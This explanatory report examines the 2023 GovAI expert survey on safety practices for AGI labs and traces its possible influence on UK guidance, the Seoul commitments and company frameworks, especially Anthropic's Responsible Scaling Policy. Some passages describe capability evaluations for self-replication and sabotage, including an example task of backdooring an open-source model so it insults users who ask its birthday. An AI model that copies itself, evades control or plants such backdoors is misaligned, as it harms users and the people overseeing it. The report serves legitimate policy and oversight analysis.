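# The 2023 GovAI Expert Survey on AGI Safety Practices and Its Influence on Frontier AI Policy

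## The survey of May 2023 and what its results can support

In May 2023 the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research institute, published a survey on how companies that build very advanced AI should manage its risks. In *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance*, Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) asked experts from AI companies, universities and civil society whether they agreed with 50 statements about what companies building such AI should do. Fifty-one experts replied, and a majority supported 49 of the statements. Over the next three years governments and AI companies wrote many practices of this kind into guidance, voluntary commitments and codes. Whether the survey contributed to this is harder to determine and depends partly on what it measured.

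GovAI began at the University of Oxford and has since become an independent non-profit, according to *Allan Dafoe*, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's profile of GovAI's founding director. The survey had seven authors. Jonas Schuett was the first, Noemi Dreksler the second and Markus Anderljung the third, followed by David McCaffary, Lennart Heim, Emma Bluemke and Ben Garfinkel. Schuett now uses the name Jonas Freund, and his GovAI staff profile, *Jonas Freund*, lists the survey among his publications.

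*Towards Best Practices in AGI Safety and Governance* defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that does at least as well as people at a broad variety of mental work. It makes no claim about when, or whether, anyone will build AGI. It defines an "AGI lab" as a company with the stated goal of building AGI, such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Anthropic, but also applies the term to Microsoft and Meta because they trained very large models.

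### Design

To select experts, the researchers chose sectors first, then organisations within each sector, then individuals within each organisation, and finally added some people from outside those organisations. They judged expertise by signs such as publications and role, and also considered who was likely to be available. This is a purposive sample, one chosen for what its members know, so the results describe that group and do not automatically extend to a wider population.

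The survey team invited 92 people and received 51 replies between 26 April and 8 May 2023, a response rate of 55.4%. Replies were anonymous, though 33 respondents later agreed to appear in a public list. On 5 May the team also held a one-hour online workshop for the same invitees, where it reminded the 21 attendees to fill in the survey.

Each statement had the form "AGI labs should do X". Respondents had to answer 30 of them and could skip the other 20, which drew between 36 and 39 answers each. The scale ran from -2 ("strongly disagree") through 0 ("neither agree nor disagree") to 2 ("strongly agree"). Respondents could also choose "I don't know", which did not count toward the means. The median respondent finished in 11 minutes, or about 13 seconds a statement for somebody who answered all 50. That is enough time to give little more than a view on a general idea.

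### Results

Agreement was high on almost every statement. The mean rating across the 50 statements was 1.39, a little under halfway from "somewhat agree" to "strongly agree". On average, 85.2% of respondents agreed somewhat or strongly with a statement. Of the 2,285 ratings, 4.5% were disagreements.

The survey's headline result was that 98% of respondents agreed that labs should carry out risk assessments before deployment, run dangerous capability evaluations (tests of whether a model can do things that could cause serious harm), commission third-party model audits (examinations by a body independent of the developer), restrict how people can use powerful models, and commission red teaming (in which outsiders attack a model to find its weaknesses). With 51 respondents, 98% is 50 people, so one changed answer would move the figure by about two percentage points. The remaining answer was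 neutral for risk assessments and usage restrictions, "don't know" for dangerous capability evaluations, and disagreement for audits and red teaming.

The counts for the five highest and five lowest means show how different the two ends of the list were:

| Practice | Mean | Agreed | Disagreed | Neutral or "I don't know" | Answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-deployment risk assessment | 1.90 | 50 | 0 | 1 | 51 |
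| Dangerous capability evaluations | 1.88 | 50 | 0 | 1 | 51 |
| Third-party model audits | 1.80 | 50 | 1 | 0 | 51 |
| Safety restrictions on use | 1.80 | 50 | 0 | 1 | 51 |
| Red teaming | 1.76 | 50 | 1 | 0 | 51 |
| Notify a state actor before deployment | 0.90 | 37 | 5 | 9 | 51 |
| Notify affected parties | 0.89 | 20 | 2 | 14 | 36 |
| Scrutiny by researchers from other labs | 0.72 | 23 | 6 | 10 | 39 |
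| Avoid capability jumps | 0.64 | 21 | 6 | 10 | 37 |
| Notify other labs | 0.44 | 16 | 5 | 17 | 38 |

Respondents supported labs hiring outside auditors and testers. They were much less supportive of labs having to tell competitors, governments or affected people about a coming release. Notifying other labs (mean score 0.4 after rounding) was the only practice without majority agreement. Avoiding capability jumps (mean score 0.6), which means not deploying a model far more capable than any existing one, had the highest rate of disagreement, at 16.2%. Even on that practice, more respondents were unsure than opposed, and no statement had a negative mean score.

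The comparison between sectors needs more care. Respondents could name more than one sector. Schuett and colleagues report a mean of 1.54 for the 25 people at AGI labs, 1.36 for the 13 in civil society and 1.16 for the 13 in academia. They call the lab group's lead over each of the others statistically significant and suggest that people closer to the technology endorse the practices more.

There are two reasons to doubt that lab respondents rated the practices higher than academics did. First, the Mann-Whitney U test pairs every observation in one group with every observation in the other and counts how often the first is higher. With 25 people in one group and 13 in the other, there are only 325 pairs, so the statistic cannot exceed 325. The paper reports 325,295 for labs against academia. The test must therefore have counted every rating as a separate observation, although up to 50 ratings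 came from the same person and one person's ratings tend to be correlated. That makes the difference look more certain than it is. Second, the paper also gives each group's mean on each practice, and a plain average of those figures comes to about 1.42 for labs, 1.45 for academia and 1.34 for civil society, which puts academics slightly ahead. The academic and civil society groups have 11 members each in that table, not 13, but the lab group has 25 in both the table and the test, and its average still does not match its reported overall mean.

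The survey found no significant differences between groups on individual practices, but the groups were probably too small to reveal any but the largest. The raw averages still suggest some differences. Lab respondents gave an average of 1.36 to pausing development when a lab detects sufficiently dangerous capabilities, while everyone else gave it 1.91. They gave 0.55 to notifying a state actor before deployment, compared with 1.45 from academics and 1.00 from civil society. They were more supportive than the others of letting rival labs' researchers examine a model before release. Support can evidently be high on average across 50 practices even when respondents are reluctant about a few that would constrain labs the most.

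### From company practice to law

The authors had a simple model of how a safety practice becomes law. Companies first experiment with ways of governing themselves, best practices emerge from those experiments, standards bodies draw on the best practices, and legislators turn the standards into law. They meant the survey mainly to help best practices emerge, but added that the steps often run in parallel, so the results could also reach standards bodies and legislators directly.

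They hoped the survey would help labs compare their own conduct with the list and look for gaps, above all in third-party model audits, dangerous capability evaluations and risk management. In the United States, regulators and legislators could use the results to rank interventions. In the European Union, the results could inform the debate over how the proposed AI Act should treat general-purpose systems, as well as the work of CEN-CENELEC, the European standards organisations then drafting technical standards for the Act. The British government had just issued a white paper on AI regulation, and they thought the findings could help it draft the rules. In *New Survey*, a summary dated 5 June 2023, Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues added that the findings could help Britain put guardrails around frontier AI, meaning highly capable general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced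 of the day.

These statements of the researchers' intent indicate where influence might appear, but they are not evidence of it. The workshop participants saw many obstacles: there were no agreed criteria for audits or dangerous capability evaluations, labs had an incentive to race, and cooperation between competitors might break antitrust law.

### Limits, and two outside evaluations

The authors acknowledged that their choice of experts was subjective and probably favoured people they already knew. The public list of respondents partly supports this, since it includes Dafoe, who was by then at Google DeepMind, and Robert Trager, who gave GovAI itself as his affiliation. No respondent gave government as their sector. The authors also did not ask respondents for their reasons, so a "somewhat agree" could hide almost any reservation.

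The wording of the statements matters more for using the results in policy. Most statements named a practice without specifying how a lab should carry it out or when it should start. One respondent might have read "should" as "now" and another as "as we approach AGI". The statement on third-party model audits, for instance, did not specify who would conduct the audit, how much access they would get or what would follow from a bad result. Schuett and colleagues suspected that this abstraction increased agreement, and they defended it as "a feature, not a bug". They argued that broad support in principle identifies the practices worth developing, and that others can then settle the details.

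That defence works for the purpose they gave it. Someone deciding where to put effort can use the finding that experts back audits far more firmly than notices to rival labs. But the defence does not justify claiming that 98% of experts support any particular audit rule, because respondents were not shown one.

In May 2025 the Unjournal, an organisation that commissions public evaluations of research, released two evaluations of the paper. Pacchiardi and Reinstein (2025), who managed the evaluations, report in *Evaluation Summary and Metrics* that both evaluators rated the work highly and considered it valuable for policy. They also disclose a minor conflict of interest in the second evaluation.

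The first evaluator worried mainly that the survey over-represented people who already favoured strict safety norms, and pointed out that over 40% of respondents worked at AGI labs. The true share is 49% (25 of 51 respondents). The paper's figure of 43.9% comes from dividing the 25 lab respondents by the 57 sector labels that respondents ticked. (The abstract of *Evaluation 1 of "Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance"* (2025) also mentions support from governments, which must be a slip.) The evaluator also objected that the statements never made respondents face a trade-off. The survey therefore cannot show whether they would still back red teaming or audits that significantly delayed a product, which is the sort of question a regulator has to settle.

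Reinstein and Pacchiardi (2025), in *Unjournal evaluation of "Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance"*, quote the second evaluator's different concern that the survey's authors took statements from labs' own practices and then found that labs agreed with them. This circularity is real, but it does not account for the headline results, because respondents from labs, academia and civil society gave nearly identical mean scores to dangerous capability evaluations (1.92, 1.91 and 1.91) and to third-party model audits (1.80, 1.82 and 1.82).

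The evaluations also contain a complaint that the authors overreached in concluding that labs needed to improve their risk management, since it was hard to see how that followed from a survey of opinion. The complaint is half right. The survey shows only that respondents wanted such things as a chief risk officer, a risk committee on the board and an internal audit team, all with means between 1.3 and 1.4. The claim that labs lacked them came from the authors' own search of public information, which found no lab that had any of the three. The conclusion needs both the survey and the search.

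### Three kinds of evidence for influence

Researchers can look for the survey's influence on later policy in citations, people and similar content, but these kinds of evidence do not carry equal weight.

A citation, meaning that a document names the survey, proves that someone involved in the drafting knew of the work, but not that it changed the text. A missing citation proves less, because officials can use research without crediting it, and confirming that a citation is missing requires reading the whole document. Thanking an institution is weaker evidence than citing a paper. The UK government's October 2023 paper *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety*, for example, thanks GovAI but does not cite the survey.

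One kind of evidence for the survey's influence is that some authors or respondents went on to advise on, draft or decide policy. Anderljung, the third author, is the clearest case. According to GovAI's *Markus Anderljung*, he has worked on secondment at the UK Cabinet Office and served as a vice-chair in the drafting of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. The survey could have influenced policy through roles like these, but people in them also draw on years of other reading and conversation.

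Similarity between the survey's statements and a later policy is the easiest evidence of influence to find, but also the easiest to misread, because most of the headline practices were in use or planned before anyone answered the survey. The survey drew its statements from individual labs' existing practices and announced plans, proposals in the literature, and talks with experts and colleagues. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all used red teaming. OpenAI had asked the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, to test GPT-4 for risky behaviour before its release, and had announced plans for third-party audits. If a later policy asks for red teaming, its drafters may have taken the idea from the survey, from the labs or from the literature the survey drew on, and the resemblance alone cannot show which.

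A resemblance between a later policy and the survey would be stronger evidence of influence if it involved practices that labs had not adopted by May 2023, such as a board risk committee. But that idea came from ordinary corporate risk management, so a drafter could have found it without GovAI. The survey's 50 statements did not include setting thresholds, which are levels of capability or risk, fixed in advance, at which a company must take specified action. How to define them was still an open question at the authors' workshop, so a later policy that rests on thresholds must have taken them from another source.

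## The UK government's paper and the Bletchley summit, 2023

On 27 October 2023, five months after the survey came out, the British government published its own list of safety practices for AI companies, *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023). It was a companion to the safety policies that the government had asked leading AI companies to publish before the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November. Governments, leading AI companies, civil society groups and academics took part in the summit, according to the roundtable summaries in the UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023).

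Emerging Processes was written for the few companies at the frontier and for people who wanted to understand and compare those companies' policies. It called its list of practices a "potential menu" and stressed that it was not suggesting or mandating any particular combination. Companies already followed some of the practices, while academics and civil society groups were still considering others. The paper also warned that some might prove infeasible or undesirable. The survey had been intended to inform the drafting of British regulation, but any influence it had here was on optional guidance.

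### The nine processes

The menu has nine processes:

1. responsible capability scaling
2. model evaluations and red teaming
3. model reporting and information sharing
4. security controls, including the protection of model weights (the learned numbers that make up a model)
5. a reporting structure for vulnerabilities
6. identifiers of AI-generated material
7. research on the risks of AI
8. preventing and monitoring misuse
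9. controls and audits of training data

Responsible capability scaling provides a framework for the other practices. A company assesses a model's risks before developing or deploying it. It also sets risk thresholds in advance, each based on an outcome it wants to avoid, such as releasing a system that significantly increases the risk of cyberattacks or fraud. It defines each threshold by observations specific enough that different people with the same information would agree on whether the model had crossed it. The company commits to particular safeguards for each threshold and assesses the remaining risk once they are in place. If a model reaches a threshold before the safeguards are ready, the company should be prepared to pause training or reduce access.

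The UK government acknowledged that evaluation science was too young for any fixed set of tests to detect every risk reliably. It therefore suggested that companies also consider expert forecasts and unexpected observations, and set lower "buffer" thresholds to trigger action early.

### Citations

The Emerging Processes paper has no bibliography, and none of its seven footnotes cites the survey. One footnote explains a term, another points to a different section of the paper, and the other five cite three publications by British public bodies and three research papers.

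The paper has so few references that the survey's absence from them means little. The drafters evidently used identifiable work without crediting it. For example, they described a "constitutional based approach" to training, in which a list of principles replaces human feedback, but gave no reference for it, although Anthropic researchers had published the method in 2022.

Footnote 5 cites Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues' *Frontier AI Regulation* (July 2023), which is an indirect link to the survey because Anderljung was also the survey's third author. *Frontier AI Regulation* argues that self-regulation would probably not be enough for frontier AI, and that governments would need ways to set safety standards, see what developers were doing and enforce compliance, possibly through licences.

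*Frontier AI Regulation* cites the survey in four footnotes. One lists it as an example of a current forum in which company practices could develop into standards. The other three use its percentages to support specific recommendations, including the headline 98% results, the 94% agreement on risk assessments before training, and the 93% agreement on pausing development when a model shows sufficiently dangerous capabilities. Anyone who followed the government's footnote would have seen the survey's main results, provided the version then online already had these notes.

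This chain of citations links the survey to the government's paper only weakly. The government cited *Frontier AI Regulation* only for the point that some training data can make a model more dangerous, and none of the survey's 50 statements dealt with auditing training data. *Frontier AI Regulation* also had 24 authors, of whom two (Anderljung and Schuett) wrote the survey and at least seven others answered it. Many of them would probably have recommended audits and evaluations without the survey.

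In its *Annual Report 2023 + Q1 2024*, the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) wrote that the survey results "were shared widely among policymakers in the EU and UK", but it mentioned no official citation of the survey. It was more specific about two other papers, reporting that witnesses had cited *Frontier AI Regulation* in testimony to both houses of the US Congress and that a GovAI report on open-sourcing AI models was the basis of a forthcoming OECD report. GovAI had good reason to mention any official citation of the survey, so it probably knew of none when it wrote the report in spring 2024.

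### People

The acknowledgements are better evidence of a connection. The government thanked nine organisations and four Oxford academics for contributions such as commenting on drafts, discussing research questions and suggesting practices. The nine include GovAI; RAND, an American research organisation whose chief executive, Jason Matheny, answered the survey; and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank where two named respondents worked. Officials also showed the document to the companies that were publishing safety policies.

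The acknowledgements do not specify who contributed what. If GovAI suggested practices, its staff could easily have drawn on the 50 they had just tested on experts, but they also had many other publications to draw on. The respondents' role is even harder to interpret, because someone at RAND who favoured third-party audits could have told officials so directly. In that case, the survey would have recorded that person's opinion but not conveyed it to the government.

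According to its annual report, GovAI also wrote a number of memos for British policymakers and seconded staff to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which was responsible for AI policy. Two of the survey's authors, Garfinkel and Heim, wrote a blog post on what the summit should try to achieve, and GovAI gave remarks at the summit. The annual report does not name the seconded staff or connect them to the Emerging Processes paper. Its only staff profile that mentions work on the summit is that of Ben Clifford, a research scholar who did not co-author the survey.

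Schuett advised the UK government on AI regulation before he joined GovAI, and Anderljung was seconded to the Cabinet Office in 2022. Both held these roles before the survey, so they could not have used them to bring its results into government. But the roles suggest that the two knew which questions officials were asking, and that knowledge may have influenced the choice of statements. Some of the similarity between the documents could therefore come from the government's influence on the survey.

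The eight expert reviewers of the summit's discussion paper, the UK government's *Capabilities and risks from frontier AI* (2023), included Irene Solaiman, a named survey respondent, and Sara Hooker, a co-author of *Frontier AI Regulation*. But the paper covers mainly what frontier AI can do and what could go wrong, and much less what companies should do about it. The government presented it as a basis for discussion, not as policy.

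Officials had plenty of expert opinion without GovAI's survey. In an annex to the discussion paper, the Government Office for Science (GO-Science, 2023) reported that more than 50 experts had contributed to its work between April and September 2023. This was the government's own consultation, separate from GovAI's survey, which had a similar number of respondents (51).

### Content

The two documents overlap considerably, though the government usually went into more detail:

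| Practice | Survey, May 2023 | Emerging Processes paper, October 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | Before training and before deployment | Before development and deployment, with new assessments after substantial changes |
| Dangerous capability evaluations | Run them, and continue after deployment | Run them before, during and after training, and regularly after deployment |
| Outside evaluation | Commission third-party model audits and red teams before deployment | Give independent evaluators enough time, the ability to fine-tune the model, and versions without safeguards |
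| Customer checks | Screen customers before they can use powerful models | Use tiered identity checks, stricter where the risk is higher |
| Incident reporting | Report accidents and near misses to state actors and other labs | Report incidents and near misses to government, and share some details with other companies and the public |
| Pausing | Pause development if a model shows sufficiently dangerous capabilities | Prepare to pause if a model reaches a threshold before the agreed safeguards are ready |
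| Emergencies | Have and practise a response plan, which might include switching systems off | Be able to withdraw a model or return to an earlier version quickly, with periodic dry runs |
| Thresholds | No statement | Set them in advance and attach safeguards to each |
| Watermarks | No statement | Research and explore them |
| Training data audits | No statement | Check data for weapons information, private details, bias and harmful content |

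The two documents are most similar in wording on incident reporting. Both ask companies to tell government about "near misses" and mention the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures. But Schuett and colleagues cited incident reporting as an example of a practice they had taken from earlier literature, and officials could have read the same literature.

Risk assessment before training is a more promising case for the survey's influence, because Schuett and colleagues had found no public information about any lab doing it. The government urged companies to devote resources to it, arguing that a dangerous model can cause harm if someone leaks or steals it. The survey's statement did not give this reason, but *Frontier AI Regulation* argued for starting regulation at the development stage, especially because a model could spread through theft or leaks before its release. It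 also quoted the survey's 94% figure for risk assessment before training. The survey could therefore have helped the idea reach the British paper through *Frontier AI Regulation*, though the argument about theft would have been persuasive without the figure.

Other passages in the government's paper also resemble *Frontier AI Regulation* more than the survey. Both papers say the purpose of company reporting is to give government "visibility into frontier AI development". Both pair evaluations of dangerous capabilities with evaluations of "controllability", meaning whether a model reliably does what its users and developers want. *Frontier AI Regulation* also states that outside evaluators need expertise, time and wide access to the model, and the government's paper describes these conditions at length. The survey's statements on audits and red teams do not include them.

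Thresholds may have a similar origin. Anderljung and colleagues proposed sorting models into four levels of assessed risk. A developer would face no extra restrictions at the lowest level. At the highest, the developer would not deploy the model and would consider deleting it. The idea may also have come from the Alignment Research Center, the non-profit that tested GPT-4. By May 2023 the center was developing a standard for dangerous capability evaluations at leading companies, and the government thanked it in the paper's acknowledgements.

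The British paper omits the survey's more distinctive ideas, which would have been the best evidence of influence. Officials recommended "robust internal accountability", which could include board approval of the scaling policy and named people responsible for key decisions, but they did not mention a board risk committee, a chief risk officer or an internal audit team.

The government also put great weight on practices that had relatively weak support in the survey. Notifying a state actor before deployment was among the five lowest-rated practices, and registering large training runs with a state actor had a below-average mean score of 1.1. The Emerging Processes paper asks for much more than either. Before training, a company would describe the model and its data to government, give the location and maximum amount of computing power it planned to use, and justify why the training run was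 safe enough. It would send updates during training, share further details at deployment, and inform government whenever a model reached a risk threshold.

Schuett and colleagues had suggested that policymakers use the survey's results to decide which measures to prioritise, but there is little sign that British officials did so. This does not mean that officials rejected the findings. Most respondents agreed with notifying a state actor, and a government has its own reasons for wanting information.

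### The July commitments as a rival source

The government identified another source for much of the paper's structure, noting that many leading companies had voluntarily committed to six of the nine processes. The White House announced these commitments on 21 July 2023. The six processes are evaluations and red teaming, information sharing, security, vulnerability reporting, identifiers of AI-generated material, and research on risks. The commitments explain why the British paper includes watermarking, although the survey had no question about it.

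The commitments do not account for responsible capability scaling, misuse monitoring or training data audits. The first two include several practices from the survey, such as pausing and customer checks. The companies are a possible source of these practices too. When the survey took place, OpenAI already listed customer checks among its safety practices, and both OpenAI and Google DeepMind monitored how people used their systems.

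The July commitments came two months after the survey, so the survey could in principle have influenced them and, through them, the British paper. GovAI does not claim this in its annual report, and the companies already knew many of the shared practices before May.

GovAI probably influenced the Emerging Processes paper, given the government's thanks, the memos and the secondments. The evidence that the survey itself influenced the paper is much weaker. Officials had probably come across it, and near-unanimous expert support may have made it easier to include a less established practice such as risk assessment before training. But every resemblance between the survey and the paper has at least one other plausible source, and the paper would probably have looked much the same without the survey.

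## Company safety frameworks and the Seoul commitments, 2023 to 2026

Version 1.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy took effect on 19 September 2023 (Anthropic, 2023), five weeks before the British government published the Emerging Processes paper, which described a similar approach called "responsible capability scaling". It was the first prominent safety framework, meaning a company's published policy on how it will assess and manage severe risks from its models. OpenAI released its Preparedness Framework in December 2023, and Google DeepMind released its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. If the survey influenced companies, these documents are a likely place to find it, because about half the respondents worked at AGI labs and the survey team had urged labs to compare their conduct with the survey's list.

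### How the thresholds work

Version 1.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sorts models into AI Safety Levels, loosely modelled on the American biosafety levels for handling dangerous biological materials. Each level sets out the security and deployment measures needed for models with certain dangerous capabilities. Anthropic placed its model at the time, Claude 2, at level 2. A model would reach level 3 if access to it substantially increased the risk of catastrophic misuse, or if it showed early signs of being able to copy itself and survive without human help. Anthropic defined a catastrophe as damage on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars.

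To test for self-replication, Anthropic proposed tasks that would take a human expert two to eight hours, such as altering an open-source language model so that it insults anyone who asks its birthday but otherwise behaves normally. A model would pass a task by succeeding at least once in ten attempts, and it would cross the threshold by passing half the tasks. Anthropic would run its evaluations every three months and after every fourfold increase in effective compute, the computing power used in training, adjusted for better methods. It aimed for a sixfold margin in effective compute between the point where the tests triggered and the point where a model became dangerous. If a model crossed the threshold before the next level's security measures were ready, Anthropic would pause training.

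None of the survey's 50 statements covers capability thresholds. The closest is statement 16, that labs should pause development "if sufficiently dangerous capabilities are detected". Of the 51 respondents, 47 agreed with it, and its mean score was 1.6. The statement doesn't specify which capabilities are dangerous enough or when development could resume. Thresholds are a way to settle both in advance. Schuett and colleagues listed what labs should do after finding dangerous capabilities, and whether labs could coordinate a pause, among the questions that needed more work.

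OpenAI and Google DeepMind also built their frameworks on thresholds. The first version of OpenAI's framework graded models from low to critical in several risk areas and allowed deployment only if the risk was medium or lower once safeguards were in place. Google DeepMind defined "critical capability levels" at which a model could cause severe harm without further protection.

Anthropic's thresholds later became less exact. In October 2024 it stopped relying on tests specified in advance and dropped the sixfold margin, because the science of evaluation could not support a precise figure. By July 2026, when version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect, the company was asking developers for "a strong argument" that they had contained a risk, and it acknowledged that people might disagree about what a good argument was. These changes moved the policy partway back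 toward the survey's more general statements.

### The Seoul commitments

On 21 May 2024 the British and South Korean governments announced that 16 companies had agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. The signatories included all five companies named as AGI labs in the survey. More companies had joined by 7 February 2025, according to the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024).

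Each company promised that before the next summit, in France in early 2025, it would publish a safety framework focused on severe risks. The framework would set thresholds at which a risk would be intolerable unless the company reduced it, explain how the company had chosen them, and describe what it would do if a model reached one. Companies would continue developing or deploying a model only if they judged that the remaining risk would stay below the thresholds. The UK government said in its press release that the companies had committed, in the most extreme cases, to "not develop or deploy a model or system at all".

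That promise is more demanding than statement 16, under which companies would only have to pause development. But the commitments were voluntary, and each company would choose its own thresholds, with input from governments "as appropriate". In a separate agreement, 27 nations agreed to develop shared thresholds, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*.

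The companies also promised to follow a list of "current best practices", which includes all six practices that the British paper had traced to the White House commitments of July 2023. Those commitments are therefore a more obvious source for the list than the survey is.

The Seoul commitments on outside scrutiny are weaker than the third-party model audits that nearly all the survey's respondents supported. The companies agreed to consider the results of outside evaluations "as appropriate" and to explain how, "if at all", outsiders took part in assessing risk. A company had to arrange external red teaming, but it could meet the transparency commitment by reporting that nobody outside had assessed its models' risks more broadly.

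### Citations

Anthropic did not cite the survey in the main text of its first policy or in the appendices on evaluations. This omission is more significant than the one in the British paper because Anthropic did credit other sources. It named the researcher Paul Christiano and ARC Evals, the evaluation team of the Alignment Research Center. It attributed its security measures to work with the team behind a forthcoming RAND report, and noted that many of its deployment measures overlapped with the White House commitments. It also mentioned "emerging government policy proposals" in Britain, the EU and the United States. GovAI could have had some indirect influence through those proposals, but Anthropic did not say which ones it meant.

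Version 3.4 does not cite the survey either. The copy of the Seoul commitments in AGORA, an online archive of AI policies, also does not cite it (*Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024*, 2024), although AGORA warns that its copies may omit footnotes.

It is not yet known whether OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's frameworks cite the survey. *Common Elements*, by METR, which grew out of ARC Evals, compares extracts from both frameworks with extracts from Anthropic's. The extracts show that the three policies have a similar structure, but the rest of either document could contain a citation.

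### Where the thresholds came from

The clearest evidence of where company safety frameworks originated is Anthropic's announcement of its first policy. Anthropic credited ARC Evals with "leadership in originating and spearheading" a broader framework for responsible scaling, which had inspired its own policy. The survey had cited the Alignment Research Center's planned evaluation standard, so on this point it drew on the center's work, and there is no sign that the center borrowed from the survey.

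The idea was also familiar to some respondents. When asked to name missing practices, one suggested that labs set "red lines" in advance. Another wanted labs to run evaluations during training and be ready to stop any run that looked dangerous. A third proposed that labs track how well their models could automate AI research, a capability for which Anthropic added a threshold in 2024. The paper lists these suggestions in an appendix without names, so nobody can trace them to a later framework. When participants in the survey's workshop discussed thresholds, their example was the amount of computing power used in a training run rather than a model's capabilities.

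In June 2024, Schuett and Anderljung of GovAI published a paper on thresholds with Leonie Koessler, who had helped with research for the survey. They distinguished capability thresholds, such as a model's ability to help a novice make a weapon, from risk thresholds, which limit how likely a given harm may be. For example, a risk threshold might be that a model must not raise the chance of a given amount of economic damage from cybercrime by more than a set number of percentage points. Risk thresholds are better grounded because they are based on the harm people want to avoid, but nobody can yet estimate such probabilities reliably. They therefore recommended that companies use risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds, then base decisions mainly on the capability thresholds.

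GovAI's paper addressed how companies should choose thresholds, but it came too late to explain why they had adopted them, because all three frameworks were already public. The Seoul text, published a month before the paper, also allowed companies to define thresholds by either model capabilities or estimates of risk.

### Respondents who worked on the frameworks

Several named respondents had roles connected to the frameworks. Allan Dafoe of Google DeepMind, GovAI's founding director, co-wrote the company's announcement of its Frontier Safety Framework with two others. Jason Clinton was Anthropic's chief information security officer. Under version 1.0 of the company's policy, the holder of that post and the chief executive would help decide whether to delete a model that overshot a safety level during training. This shows that Clinton had a role in carrying out the policy, but not that he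 helped write it.

Holden Karnofsky answered the survey while at Open Philanthropy, a funder of AI safety research, and later joined Anthropic. On the day Anthropic released version 3.0 of its policy, Karnofsky (2026) defended the changes at length in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He said the views were his own and not the company's, so the post is stronger evidence that he supported the changes than that he helped draft them.

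Toby Shevlane and Lewis Ho, also of Google DeepMind, had worked on the underlying tests. Shevlane was the lead author of a paper on evaluating models for extreme risks, published in May 2023, the same month as the survey. His co-authors included Ho, Dafoe, Christiano and two of the survey's authors, Garfinkel and Anderljung. People who would later advise on, write or study frameworks were already working together on dangerous capability evaluations.

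It is hard to treat respondents' later careers as evidence of the survey's influence, because the survey team chose people partly for their roles at important organisations, and some of them were always likely to write safety policies. A respondent who favoured dangerous capability evaluations in May 2023 and helped require them a year later had probably held the same view throughout. The survey could have influenced that person only if its results changed their mind or helped them persuade colleagues. The second is plausible, since near-unanimous support from experts could help win over a sceptical executive, but the only evidence of it would be in internal papers or somebody's recollection.

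### The survey's practices at Anthropic in 2026

Anthropic's current policy is detailed enough to compare with individual statements:

| Survey statement | Agreed | Anthropic's policy, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Commission third-party model audits before deployment | 50 of 51 | Outside review of risk reports, required only in some cases |
| Commission third-party audits of governance | 32 of 37 | Third-party check on main procedures about once a year |
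| Have an independent internal audit team | 44 of 51 | Regular internal review, with no independent team specified |
| Treat internal deployment like external deployment | 28 of 36 | Published risk analysis for the most significant internal models |
| Pause if a model shows sufficiently dangerous capabilities | 47 of 51 | Delay in set circumstances that depend on competitors |

The outside review could be demanding, since reviewers must have no financial interest in Anthropic, receive a nearly unredacted report, and publish their criticisms. However, Anthropic must arrange a review only if its trustees ask for one, or if a report covers a model capable of automating AI research and omits information that an outside safety researcher would need. The survey's statement called for an audit before deployment, but Anthropic's reports come out every three to six months regardless of model releases,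 and reviewers receive them after the chief executive has approved them.

The yearly check matches a survey item more closely. It is roughly a governance audit, since it covers whether Anthropic followed its own procedures but not whether the results were safe. Respondents gave governance audits a mean score of 1.3, well below the score for model audits, so Anthropic has more fully adopted the less popular of the two practices.

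An internal audit team could have been evidence of the survey's influence, because Schuett and colleagues had found no lab that had one. Their statement called for a team that is independent of senior management and reports to the board. Anthropic promises an internal review of how it carries out the policy but does not promise that independence. Since 2023 it has had a Responsible Scaling Officer, a role that somewhat resembles the survey's chief risk officer. But the officer's main job is to carry out the policy, while the survey described a senior executive responsible for risk management in general.

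In 2023 Anthropic's level 3 deployment measures applied whether staff or customers were using a model. In 2024 it exempted internal use from the most intensive red teaming and relied on access controls and monitoring instead. Since 2026 it has had to publish an analysis within 30 days of determining that an internal model poses significantly greater risks of sabotage or automated research than the models it has already analysed. The survey's statement on internal deployment, which respondents rated fairly low with a mean of 1.0, included a risk assessment before deployment. Anthropic can publish its analysis after staff have started using the model.

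### Anthropic's 2026 change on pausing

The summary of version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) described a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. In version 3.0, effective 24 February 2026, Anthropic no longer made this commitment unilaterally. It listed what it would do regardless of its rivals separately from what it thought the whole industry should do, and moved the stricter safeguards to the second list.

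Anthropic's reason was a collective action problem. It argued that the risk to society depends on every developer. If one company paused while others continued, the companies with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the one that paused could no longer do safety research on the most advanced models. Anthropic acknowledged that this had not yet happened but thought it likely enough to prepare for. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive telling *TIME* that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

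Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations, both involving models that could replace its entire research staff at a competitive cost or dramatically accelerate AI progress. If it has such a model, or soon will, and clearly leads, it will delay until it can make a strong case that it has contained catastrophic risk, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If all its relevant competitors can make such a case, it will delay until it matches them. Neither promise covers the situation Anthropic considers likely, in which a less careful rival is close behind. In that case, it says it would "strongly consider" pausing. In April 2026, Anthropic (2026) clarified that it remained free to pause whenever it saw fit.

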